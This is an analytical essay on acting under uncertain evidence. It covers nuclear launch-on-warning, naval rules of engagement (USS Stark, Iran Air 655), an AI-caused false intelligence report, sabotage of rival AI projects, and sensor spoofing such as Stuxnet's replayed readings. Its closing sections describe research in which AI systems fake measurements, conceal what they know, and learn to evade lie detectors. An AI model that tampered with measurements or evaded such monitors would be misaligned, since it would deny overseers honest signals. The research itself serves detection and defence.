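A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use It*, write that planners allowed at least five of those minutes for the launch sequence. That left at most 25 minutes to detect and assess the attack, contact the president and decide how to respond. When Zbigniew Brzezinski was national security adviser, the president had three to seven minutes to decide. Submarines can fire from much closer, and early American radars gave only three to seven minutes'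 warning of submarine-launched missiles. Soviet leaders faced similar pressure in 1983 from the American Pershing II, which could reach Soviet territory from West Germany in under ten minutes.

Supporters of launch on warning want to deny an enemy any hope of winning with a surprise attack. An enemy who expects to hit empty silos has less reason to attack them. In the 1970s American planners feared that thousands of Soviet warheads could destroy their land-based missiles and command posts, leaving the country unable to retaliate. The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2018 argued that the option to launch promptly "maximizes decision time", presumably because the president can spend most of the incoming missiles' flight time deciding if US forces can launch at once.

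The case for waiting starts from the fact that a retaliatory launch does not stop the incoming warheads. If the warning is true, a country that waits loses the missiles and command posts that the attack destroys, and perhaps some of the deterrent effect, but the people under the warheads die either way. How long a country can wait therefore depends on how much of its force will survive. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations in which hundreds of American silos survive a first strike. They add that the United States would then have more warheads per target than before, because many Russian silos would be empty. American missile submarines are a further reserve. Soviet planners reasoned similarly. One document assumed that only 15 percent of their mobile launchers would survive, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

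William Odom, a White House military adviser, wrote in a 1979 memorandum that warning systems were "just not good enough" to show that American missiles were under attack. He also wrote that a prompt launch would hit empty Soviet silos. The National Security Archive has published the memorandum.

The argument for waiting is probably stronger, at least for a country with submarines and hardened silos. It is weaker for a country with a small arsenal at a few known sites, where a first strike could leave nothing to retaliate with. It also depends on someone with authority surviving to give the order, which is why the Soviet Union wanted Perimeter.

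Russia's present position is unclear. In its 2020 doctrine, Russia reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if it receives "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way to Russia or its allies, and a 2024 amendment extends this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig reads this as permission to launch on warning but suspects it may be meant to make an attacker less certain. The geography and surviving forces that led Soviet planners to wait have not changed.

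Falcone and colleagues support "decide under attack", a compromise proposed by James Winnefeld, a former NORAD commander. The president could respond to a warning by ordering a delayed strike. The forces would prepare, and the president could cancel or change the order if the warning proved false. The strike would wait for stronger evidence, such as agreement from more sensors or confirmation that warheads had exploded. The order would still stand if the president died or communications failed.

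The last provision needs care because a delayed order that takes effect unless someone cancels it makes lost communications part of the trigger, as in a dead-man switch. Falcone and colleagues recognise that an enemy might fake an attack across several systems and then block the cancellation, but they argue that other channels should still work because a false attack destroys nothing. Requiring detected explosions before the order could take effect, as the Soviet procedure did, would be a firmer safeguard.

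A nuclear explosion is the clearest evidence. American satellites carry sensors to detect its distinctive mix of light, radio pulse and radiation. Nuño and Standley note that only an explosion at the end of a missile's track shows that the missile was nuclear. They describe the probability of a false alarm as extremely low, but not zero. An explosion also does not prove that a large attack is under way, and SI 534-16 requires a separate assessment of each explosion.

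### AI in early warning

There is now far more data to process than the officers of 1980 handled. The American control station in Colorado may track between six and 20 missiles on a quiet shift, according to a figure Hayes quotes, while the warring sides in recent wars have fired hundreds in a day. Software that combines satellite, radar and intelligence data can sort these launches faster than people can, and the minutes saved could be used to check the alarm or to give the president longer to decide. STRATCOM has not published how much AI the warning system contains. Hayes assumes that it already uses various AI applications, but doubts that a system designed around ballistic missiles can give good warning of cruise missiles and drones.

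Falcone and colleagues illustrate the main risk with a fictional sergeant in 2028. He is used to checking each warning against the raw sensor data, but a new machine-learning system does not show him the data, and he has less than two minutes to report. An officer who sees only the words "attack in progress", without a radar trace, cannot check whether the signal looks like a missile.

Such a system would also have very few real examples to learn from, so developers would have to train it largely on simulated attacks, which depend on intelligence about foreign missiles. A system trained mainly on Russian and Chinese missiles might misclassify a new North Korean one. Correct reports of "no attack" every day would reveal little about this weakness, but they would lead users to trust the system to recognise a real attack, which nobody had been able to test.

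Podvig draws a related warning from 1980, when officers gave weight to a display of random numbers even though direct sensor data showed no attack. He asks what they would have done with an assessment from a sophisticated AI system, particularly if NORAD could not explain how the system reached it. The numbers changed so erratically that the officers grew suspicious. A language model or a well-designed fusion program could remove that clue by turning the same bad input into a coherent picture.

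Combining data also makes it easier for a forecast of intent to influence the reading of a sensor. During a crisis, a program that uses such a forecast may classify a doubtful heat source as a missile when it would have classified the same source as a fire a month earlier. Taking the crisis into account is reasonable, because an attack is more likely then. But an official who sees the program's high score may assume that it comes from the satellite alone and raise the estimate again because of the crisis. The official has then counted the forecast twice and mistaken part of it for independent confirmation. The opposite mistake is just as possible. If the forecast is peace, the program may discount signs of a real attack, as people did in Hawaii in 1941.

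Designers could avoid this by showing the sensor readings and the forecast separately, with direct access to the original data. They should also have each type of sensor's data assessed separately before any program combines the results. Dual phenomenology loses much of its value if one model interprets both the heat and the radar echo, because a flaw in that model could make both assessments wrong, a common-cause failure. Hart and Goldwater similarly recommended that one command judge whether an attack was under way and another be responsible for the response.

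Governments have so far concentrated on who makes the decision. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to China's account, quoted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. None of these statements specifies what evidence the humans need. A president could comply with them and still launch because an AI system predicted an attack, without waiting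 for explosions.

An agreement on evidence would be harder to reach, because each side would have to disclose some of its procedures and believe what the other disclosed. The Soviet Union never told the United States that it planned to wait for explosions, and Podvig doubts that the Americans would have believed it. Hayes still wants nuclear states to start by sharing their warning procedures, since even the basic terms in SI 534-16 are unfamiliar to the governments whose missiles it covers.

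## What happens when armed forces act on intent, and when they wait?

Nobody has tested a nuclear warning rule against a real attack, but soldiers and ships' captains regularly have to decide whether to shoot first. Investigators have reconstructed some of these decisions minute by minute, so we can compare the evidence a crew had with what it believed.

### Hostile act and hostile intent

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Standing Rules of Engagement* (2005) gives American forces general orders on when they may use force. Part of the text is classified. *Tackling Tough Choices* (2016), a Harvard law clinic's report, notes that an Army legal handbook reprints the unclassified excerpts, including the definition of hostile intent.

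A *hostile act* is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people and property they have orders to protect. *Hostile intent* is the threat of an imminent use of force against them. Commanders judge whether force is imminent from everything they know at the time, and imminent force need not be immediate. *Marine Corps Embassy Security Guards and other special security* restates the policy that unit commanders have a right and a duty to defend their units against either. If a higher authority has declared an enemy force hostile, American troops may attack it without observing a hostile act or hostile intent.

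Sensors or witnesses can detect a hostile act, whereas hostile intent is a prediction. The rules require the other side to have *demonstrated* its intent, so a commander needs to point to visible behaviour, such as an aimed weapon or a fast approach. However, harmless people often behave the same way. Gaston (2017) reports that civilians in Afghanistan were killed for coming too close to checkpoints or convoys, for running away when international forces approached, and for tending irrigation ditches. Running is weak evidence of an attack because a frightened farmer may run from soldiers as readily as an insurgent does.

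Armies keep a broad definition because it also lets soldiers respond to real threats in time. Corn, in *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense*, wants to recalibrate the American rules because they apply law made for states to the decisions of units and individual soldiers.

### May a state defend itself before an attack?

The UN Charter prohibits countries from using force against each other, but Article 51 preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers have disagreed since 1945 about whether a state may use force in self-defence before the attack occurs.

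The restrictive reading takes the words literally, so a state must wait for an armed attack before using force. Otherwise each government could decide for itself that a rival was about to strike, and no court could correct a mistake in time. Some lawyers who take this view accept that an attack begins before anyone is hurt, for example when missiles leave their launchers or a fleet sails with orders to strike. Under their interpretation, a defender could shoot at a missile in flight but not at one that might be launched next week.

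Supporters of the permissive reading argue that the word "inherent" preserves an older right that included defence against an imminent attack. They usually cite the case of the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that carried supplies to rebels in Canada. In 1837 a British force crossed the Niagara River, set the boat on fire and killed an American. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". He added that the force must not be unreasonable or excessive.

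Webster's standard allows a state to act on a prediction, but only near the decision deadline, when waiting longer would make defence impossible. In 2002 the US government proposed a much looser standard, under which it could act against a sufficiently grave threat even if the time and place of the attack were uncertain. Two years later, a panel appointed by the UN secretary-general accepted self-defence against an imminent attack but wanted the Security Council to deal with more distant threats. The International Court of Justice, in its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua, expressly left open whether a state may act against an imminent attack.

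Governments have been more willing to condemn particular cases. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, it argued that it was defending itself against a bomb Iraq would later build. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike. Iraq had a reactor, but an attack on Israel was at least several uncertain steps away.

### USS Stark, 17 May 1987

In 1987, Iran and Iraq were attacking ships in the Persian Gulf to damage each other's oil trade, and American warships were patrolling there. On the evening of 17 May, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark, killing 37 of its crew. The Department of the Navy (2018) has released a redacted copy of the official investigation. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* describes this investigation as more authoritative than a congressional inquiry because the Navy cross-examined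 everyone involved, while the congressional staff interviewed only enlisted sailors.

The captain knew that Iraqi aircraft had recently flown attack runs farther south than usual. At 20:15 he told the officer on duty in the combat information center, where the crew monitors sensors and controls weapons, to watch an approaching Iraqi aircraft closely. An American radar plane was tracking it, and another warship repeatedly reported by radio that the aircraft was flying a "ship attack profile".

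Stark's own radar showed the aircraft by about 21:01. At 21:03, when it was 43 nautical miles (80 kilometres) away, an operator asked to send a standard radio warning. The duty officer answered, "No, wait". He assumed the aircraft would pass harmlessly at least 11 nautical miles away, although an operator had just told him it would pass within four. The team prepared to collect data for a routine report.

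At about 21:05, the fighter turned towards the ship from 32.5 nautical miles away, inside the Exocet's nominal range of 38. Nobody in the room noticed the turn at the time. The pilot launched the first missile at about 21:07, just as the duty officer saw the change of course and tried to have the captain called. Stark sent its first radio warning a minute later. The first missile struck at about 21:09, and the second hit 20 to 30 seconds later.

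The crew never fired a weapon or launched a decoy. The ship's close-in gun, an automatic weapon for shooting down missiles, stayed on standby, and its operator had gone to the toilet. The crew armed the decoy launchers less than two minutes before the impact.

The rules allowed the crew to act. They included the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack", and they required a ship to take further steps if an aircraft ignored its warnings. The crew could have sent a warning at 21:03, called the captain, staffed the empty weapons station and turned the ship to give its weapons a clear line of fire. Each of these interim steps would have had little downside if the pilot had meant no harm.

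The crew also had about two minutes after the launch when they did not need to guess the pilot's intent. A lookout saw a bright light on the horizon at about 21:07, but the crew first took it for a surface contact. Decoys and the close-in gun are meant for missiles already in flight, so the crew could have prepared them in advance and still waited for a hostile act before firing. We cannot tell whether these defenses would have saved the ship, since the gun had an intermittent fault. Still, the Stark case supports preparing defenses early more than it supports firing early.

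The Iraqi pilot also seems to have acted on a mistaken inference. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Declares Stark Was Inside War Zone; Pentagon Denies It*, Iraq maintained that he felt sure his target was inside a war zone declared by Iran. American position data put the ship nearly 20 miles outside that zone. Even if he had been right about the ship's position, he could not have known from it whose ship it was.

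### Iran Air 655, 3 July 1988

After the attack on Stark, the US military revised its rules for commanders in the Gulf, clarifying their authority to act on hostile intent. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) includes a letter by Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He wrote that the military had stressed to commanders "that they do not have to be shot at before responding".

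The cruiser USS Vincennes arrived with these instructions and alarming intelligence reports. Iran was reportedly training pilots for suicide missions and adapting aircraft to attack ships. It had moved at least one F-14 fighter to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used, and American intelligence warned of an unusual attack over the 4 July weekend. Ships were under local orders to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

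On the morning of 3 July, Vincennes was exchanging fire with small Iranian boats when Iran Air 655 took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Investigators could compare the instrument readings on the ship's data tapes with what the crew believed.

| Time (UTC) | Distance (nautical miles) | What the instruments recorded | What the crew believed or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | An aircraft at 900 feet | Treated it as unidentified and assumed hostile |
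| 06:50 | 40 | A civilian identification code, and for a moment a military one | Concluded that it was an F-14 and kept sending warnings |
| 06:51 | 28 | The aircraft still approaching | Told headquarters the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away |
| 06:52 | 20 | A climb through 10,000 feet | The captain decided not to fire yet |
| 06:53 | 16 to 12 | A continuing climb | An operator began reporting a descent |
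| 06:54:05 | 9 | A climb through 13,000 feet | The captain turned the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 feet, still climbing | Two missiles hit the airliner |

All 290 people on board died.

The crew's belief that the aircraft was an F-14 came from a single reading. Military and civilian aircraft carry transponders, which answer a radio query with a code. An operator once received a military code that intelligence reports had linked to Iranian F-14s, but the code never appeared again. The ship's main radar showed only the airliner's civilian code, and Airbus said it had never delivered an airliner equipped to send the military code. The operator had aimed the query at the area around the airfield, and the device did not automatically follow the target as it moved. Investigators thought the code might have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the weather that day carried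 signals unusually far.

The altitude error is harder to explain. The operator who reported a descent had a display that would have shown a steady climb. The captain's chief adviser on air defence also had the correct figures on his console, but passed on the report without checking them. He testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he had found reliable. The captain was busy with the boats, and the large screens he was watching could not show altitude in real time.

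Medical specialists suggested that the operator had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced of a story rejects or misreads data that does not fit it. Three other crew members also believed that the aircraft was descending, but the investigators could not establish that they had reached this belief independently. They may all have been listening to the same shouted reports.

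According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe also gave the public the wrong account at first, announcing that the aircraft had been diving outside its normal air corridor. The investigation found that it had been climbing inside the corridor.

### Did the misread altitude decide the matter?

The senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the report of a rapid descent mattered. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, thought it "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked within the next nine miles. He also pointed out that the aircraft had come from a military airfield during a battle, was heading for the ship, and did not answer. He thought the captain was entitled to suspect a link with the boats until somebody disproved it,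 and that nobody had.

Both officers judged that the captain had acted reasonably given what he knew. He learned of the aircraft about four minutes before he fired. He held fire when it came within 20 miles because the ship had detected no radar emissions from it. But Iranian aircraft could launch Maverick missiles from up to 13 nautical miles away, and he wanted to fire before the aircraft came much closer than ten. Crowe placed most of the blame on Iran, for starting the fight with the boats and letting an airliner fly into it.

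Still, the signs Crowe listed were weak evidence of an attack. The airliner's assigned route ran almost directly over the ship, so any aircraft on that route would have approached it. The fleet had briefed its crews that neither Iranian nor commercial aircraft would answer on the military distress frequency. Ships also sent warnings on a civilian frequency but did not make clear which aircraft they were addressing. Airliners normally carry no equipment to detect a warship's radar locking on to them.

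The base rates conflicted. More than 1,700 commercial flights passed through Oman's air traffic control centre in one week that July, and Iranian fighters had rarely attacked ships since August 1986. But American ships had issued 150 challenges to aircraft in the month before the shootdown, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. A sailor could reasonably expect a challenged aircraft to be military, though most military flights are not attacks. The gun battle also made an attack more likely than usual.

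Two provisions in the orders made a mistaken prediction hard to correct. Crews normally had to identify an aircraft positively before engaging it, but could skip this step if it had demonstrated hostile intent. A crew that wrongly inferred intent could therefore engage without the identification that could have exposed the mistake. The orders also warned that a suicide attacker would probably appear to operate normally until the last moment. That may have been true, but it meant that normal behaviour was little evidence that an airliner was harmless.

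Under the threshold formula, the certainty required before firing depends heavily on how many people an attack on the ship would kill. If an attack would have killed 37 people, as on Stark, and a mistaken shot would kill 290, the captain should have been 89 percent sure before firing. If the attack would have killed 400, he should have been 42 percent sure. This calculation counts only lives and assumes that every mistaken shot would hit a full airliner, but even at the lower threshold the captain would need more than a suspicion.

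The attack on Stark clearly made American commanders more afraid of waiting. The revised rules were not solely to blame for the Vincennes shootdown, because the sentence about not absorbing a first attack was in force before either incident. Both crews overlooked data that contradicted what they expected. Stark's crew missed a turn towards the ship by an aircraft they thought was harmless, and the crew of Vincennes missed that the aircraft they expected to attack was climbing. A lower threshold for firing would not have corrected either error. Crowe's letter recommended displaying "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen and asked for a senior officer to confirm important reports just before firing.

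Better radar has not removed the danger. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* recounts that in December 2024 the cruiser fired two missiles at two American fighters over the Red Sea and hit one. The Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, had been firing missiles at American ships, and the crew mistook a returning jet for one of those missiles. According to the Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, a military lawyer in the strike group noticed that displays marked the supposed missile as friendly. The officer in charge of the watch did not give the order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

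### The Chinese ship in 2026

An error in a written report can have the same effect as a shouted one. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) cites four unnamed sources for its account that American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. According to an intelligence report, the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

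*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises CNN's account of the error. An analyst at a special operations command gave intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest to a chatbot, which combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. The familiar format apparently made the report look like conventional analysis.

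Two of the sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and military aircraft were already in the air. Officials then examined the underlying intelligence, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

The account rests on CNN's sources alone, and articles in other outlets that repeat it are not independent confirmation. The Pentagon and the special operations command for the Pacific did not respond to CNN. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Nobody can check the source's remark about a war, because it is a judgement about how China would have reacted.

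If the account is accurate, the chatbot made a claim about cargo already on board, not a prediction of anyone's intent, and somebody could have checked it against the original documents. But the officers who received the report saw only a conclusion, much as the captain of Vincennes heard "descending" without seeing the altitude. They could not tell that a chatbot had combined the sources, or that the second use of AI had improved only the presentation.

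The captain of the Vincennes had minutes to decide, but a cargo ship takes days to cross an ocean, so there was probably time for an analyst to reread the manifest before any aircraft took off. Boarding the ship would have shown what it carried, but sending armed troops onto a Chinese vessel is a dangerous way to get evidence. Officials checked the source just in time. CNN found no single military-wide standard that would have required them to check AI-generated information earlier.

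### Sabotaging a rival's AI project

Some proposals would have states act on much less certain evidence. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to deter one another from seeking dominance through AI. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other could destroy it in return.

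Under MAIM, a state that saw a rival making an aggressive bid for dominant AI would sabotage the project. It could begin with covert sabotage, move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. Each side would expect this response, so neither should start such a project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says such a regime may arise by default, and cites precedents such as the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme. It adds that a state might also attack because it feared the rival would lose control of its AI.

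If a state waits until a rival has an AI system powerful enough to disable other countries' defences, it may be too late for anyone to stop the rival. The state therefore has to decide whether to act before the system is finished, based on how close it thinks the rival is and what it thinks the rival intends to do with the system.

An AI project's purpose and progress are both hard to observe. Satellites can photograph a data centre and its power supply, but the same computers can serve ordinary customers or train a system meant for military dominance. A better training method could also speed up a project without visibly changing the building. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says stability depends on each side being able to see enough of the other's work and to sabotage it. A state that sees too little may miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one.

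Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose to deal with this by gathering more information, through espionage and mutually agreed verification. They also want greater transparency, so that a state can sabotage a dangerous project and spare everyday AI services. Each side's readiness to sabotage would have to be common knowledge, so that neither misreads a cyberattack as the start of a wider war. They also suggest off-switches that states could use jointly to halt a project.

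These measures would help, but they differ in how much cooperation they require. Espionage needs no consent, but a spy who has broken into a laboratory's network to observe it may also be able to destroy the network, so the rival may mistake observation for an attack. Verification and joint off-switches avoid that problem, but they require cooperation between states that fear each other enough to threaten sabotage. Common knowledge of the threat also would not show who caused a particular failure. If an electrical fault started a fire in a data centre during a crisis, the owner might blame a rival.

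The escalation ladder offers a partial answer, because mistakes on its lower rungs do less harm. Suppose that covertly delaying a harmless project does one twentieth as much damage as letting a dangerous one succeed. The state would need to be only about 5 percent sure that a project is dangerous before delaying it. If bombing the data centre would start a war as bad as the danger it was meant to prevent, the state would need to be at least 50 percent sure.

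States may not always be able to stop a rival's AI project with cyberattacks or other sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual deterrence would slow both sides' AI development, whereas a race would speed it up. But it warns that if leading AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, states could deter each other only by threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. AI companies already have good reason to improve their security, to protect their models from theft. The same security would keep out a rival's spies, so the rival would know less about the project at the point when missile strikes became the only way to stop it.

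## Can physical evidence be wrong or faked?

The crew of USS Vincennes misread instruments that were correct, but instruments can also be wrong. A sensor can break, an enemy can feed it a false signal, or the system it monitors can alter its readings. Any of these can make a trigger that requires physical evidence act on something that never happened.

### A faulty sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and farther forward. In a few unusual manoeuvres, such as the approach to a stall, when the wings are about to lose lift, this makes the control column feel lighter than American rules allow. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air) is high. A vane on each side of the nose measures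 this angle, but MCAS read only one vane on each flight.

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with 189 people on board. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian investigation, found that the left sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right one throughout the flight. A repair shop had miscalibrated the left sensor, and mechanics had fitted it the evening before. When the pilots retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down. Each time the captain raised the nose with the electric trim switch, which adjusts the tail, MCAS reset and could push again five seconds later. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, who corrected too little. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing everyone on board.

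On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. According to EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the left angle-of-attack reading jumped to 74.5 degrees in three quarters of a second, while the right one peaked at 15.3. MCAS, an automated flight-control function, gave four nose-down commands. The pilots switched off the electric trim before the third, so that command had no effect, but they could not adjust the tail by hand. The electric trim was on again two and a half minutes later, and the fourth command came before the final dive.

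The faulty sensor on the Ethiopian flight showed an angle of attack of 74.5 degrees, which is impossible for an airliner climbing after takeoff, so even a simple check for impossible values would have caught it. The same check would probably have missed the Lion Air fault. At one point on that flight, the left sensor showed 18 degrees and the right one showed minus 3, and only comparing the two could reveal that something was wrong.

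The bad readings also distorted the airspeed and altitude on the captain's display and set off an almost continuous stall warning. One faulty sensor looked like several problems, and the stall warning appeared to support MCAS, although both relied on the same reading. Boeing had meant every MAX to show a message when the two sensors disagreed, but a software error limited it to aircraft with an optional indicator, which Lion Air had not chosen. Another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the night before. They worked out after 3 minutes and 40 seconds that they should switch off the electric trim, and landed safely, but the captain's written report left out the stall warning and the trim problem.

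Boeing accepted a single sensor because it had classed an unwanted MCAS command as a "major" failure rather than a "hazardous" one. According to KNKT, a major failure is allowed once in 100,000 flight hours and a hazardous one only once in 10 million. KNKT adds that Boeing had to search in detail for single faults only for hazardous failures. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds. Its simulator tests covered a tail movement of 0.6 degrees, although MCAS could move the tail by 2.5 degrees at low speed. The tests also left out repeated commands and the other warnings that a bad sensor would cause at the same time.

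The sensors were very reliable. In 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, Boeing recorded 25 stall warnings on 737s during or soon after take-off, or about one per 10 million hours. Angle-of-attack faults caused most of them. But airline pilots rarely fly close to a stall, so a very high angle-of-attack reading in ordinary flight was more likely to come from a fault than from real danger.

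According to the American regulator's account of the repairs (FAA, 2022), MCAS now compares the two sensors and ignores them if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, which makes a false alarm less likely. Two readings are not enough to identify the faulty sensor, but MCAS can safely do nothing when they disagree because the aircraft rarely needs it. MCAS also acts only once per event and leaves the pilots enough control to counter it with the column alone, so a false alarm does less harm.

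Both crashes had causes besides the single sensor. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* counts nine contributing factors in the Indonesian report, including gaps in the maintenance log. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* notes that the Ethiopian pilots also lacked a suitable procedure and training.

### False signals and replayed readings

A working sensor can still give a false reading if someone supplies the signal it responds to. The accelerometers in phones and drones measure motion through the movement of a tiny weight on springs, but sound at the right pitch can also shake that weight. In peer-reviewed experiments from 2017, Timothy Trippel of the University of Michigan and his colleagues tested 20 models of accelerometer from five manufacturers. Using only sound, they could distort the readings of 15 models and make 13 give readings the researchers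 chose. With a five-dollar speaker, they made a fitness tracker count steps nobody had taken. Sound weakens with distance, so this kind of deception mainly threatens devices that an attacker can get close to.

An attacker can also change a sensor's readings before they reach the people who use them, without tampering with the sensor itself. Stuxnet, a malicious program, sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes how it recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop during an attack. The operators' screens and the alarm software both received the recording, so the plant appeared to be running normally. The plant's own control program also kept running on false inputs.

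More sensors connected to the same controllers would not have helped, because Stuxnet could have replayed their readings as well. However, software could check whether the readings repeat every 21 seconds, as the recording did, because real readings contain small random variations that never repeat exactly. An operator could also make a small, harmless change to the process and see whether the readings respond, because recorded readings would not.

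A recording could not hide broken machines from someone standing next to them. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* reports that a major problem hit at least 11 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges, in one part of the plant between November 2009 and late January 2010. But officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency said that up to 10 percent of these centrifuges failed in a normal year, so the Iranians had an innocent explanation for the damage. Inspection alone could show that centrifuges had broken, but not that someone had sabotaged them.

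### The diamond that is gone

The watched system may also alter its own sensors. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems do what people want, described such a case in a 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, or getting an AI system to reveal what it knows. In the thought experiment, an AI system called SmartVault operates a vault's locks and machinery to protect a diamond. Its actions are too complicated for the owner to follow, so the owner judges them by a camera. Training rewards the system whenever the camera shows the diamond in place.

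If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the camera shows the same image as before and the training gives the same reward. The system may therefore learn actions that allow or even cause the swap, without any aim of deceiving the owner.

The owner can make the deception harder by adding a scale, a thermometer and a second camera. But if the diamond can be gone while every instrument gives its usual reading, the owner will label that outcome "safe". An AI system trained to answer questions from such labels could learn to report whether the diamond is there, or only whether the instruments indicate that it is. Both ways of answering fit all the owner's labels, and they differ only in cases the owner cannot check.

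ARC hopes to distinguish a real diamond from faked readings by examining how the AI system predicts the readings. The instruments normally agree because a real diamond affects them all, whereas after tampering they agree because someone or something arranged it. If these two causes leave different traces inside the system, a detector could find the tampering even when all the readings agree.

ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers whether such a detector must exist and compares the problem to testing for prime numbers. Fermat's test for whether a number n is prime picks a random smaller number a and checks whether aⁿ leaves the remainder a when divided by n. Every prime passes. Most other numbers soon fail, but a few, such as 561 (3 × 11 × 17), pass for every a. 561 passes for a different reason than primes do, because 560 happens to be divisible by 2, 10 and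 16, each of which is one less than a prime factor of 561. Someone who knows only Fermat's test can repeat it forever without learning that 561 is not prime, just as an owner learns nothing from another photograph of the same picture.

Mathematicians did not find tests that separate primes from these composite numbers until the 1970s. ARC knows of no clear case in which two mechanisms are impossible to tell apart, but the post gives only about a 20 percent chance that a general principle of this kind is true and strong enough to rule out tampering.

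### Can software detect tampering?

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built an experiment based on the vault. *Measurement tampering* occurs when an AI system manipulates several measurements to fake a good result. The researchers generated thousands of short programs in which a "protector" and a "robber" act on a list that at first contains a diamond. Three measurements then check the contents' shine, hardness and printed description. In one example, the robber removes the diamond, but a rock passes the hardness check and altered code fakes the other two results.

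The researchers trained a small language model to predict the measurements. They then tried to turn it into a detector of whether the diamond was really there, without giving it the true answer for any of the difficult programs. One method used cases in which the measurements disagreed, which suggests that someone tampered and only partly succeeded. It did better than simple methods on three of the four datasets. In the fourth, the task was to detect whether code that passed its tests was correct. This task is the closest of the four to ordinary engineering, and none of the new methods helped much with it. A detector trained on the true answers still performed best.

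These results are preliminary. Roger and colleagues planted the tampering themselves instead of training an AI system that tampered. Their most successful method also depends on failed tampering attempts that leave traces, which a careful enough system might avoid.

More recent experiments test whether a large language model contains information about tampering or hidden knowledge, and whether people can extract it. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) changed words in a model's answer while the model was writing it. All 19 models assigned a lower probability to the text after the change, so the alteration had registered internally, but almost none reported it. When they did mention something odd, they attributed it to a typo, a joke or the user. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) altered the record of earlier conversation. When 14 models continued the conversation without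 being asked about tampering, each mentioned it in fewer than 1 percent of cases, although some could detect it when asked. A model's silence is therefore not a reliable sign that its records are intact, and an operator should at least ask the model whether they have been altered.

A detector that reads a model's internal activity doesn't rely on what the model outputs, but it is still a sensor, and training can defeat it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a method that detects knowledge a model withholds. After the researchers trained a model to evade the method, the model could still use the knowledge, but the signal fell to the level for facts it had never learned. The paper retracts an earlier claim that one version of the detector could withstand such training. *Seamless Deception* (2026) uses only the models' output. It trains a classifier to distinguish stories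 by models that conceal something from stories by models that do not, and reports that larger models conceal better.

None of these four papers tests the vault problem directly, because they concern text and stored knowledge rather than predictions of physical events. They suggest, however, that a detector that works on models that have not learned to evade it may not work on models that have.

### Voting among sensors

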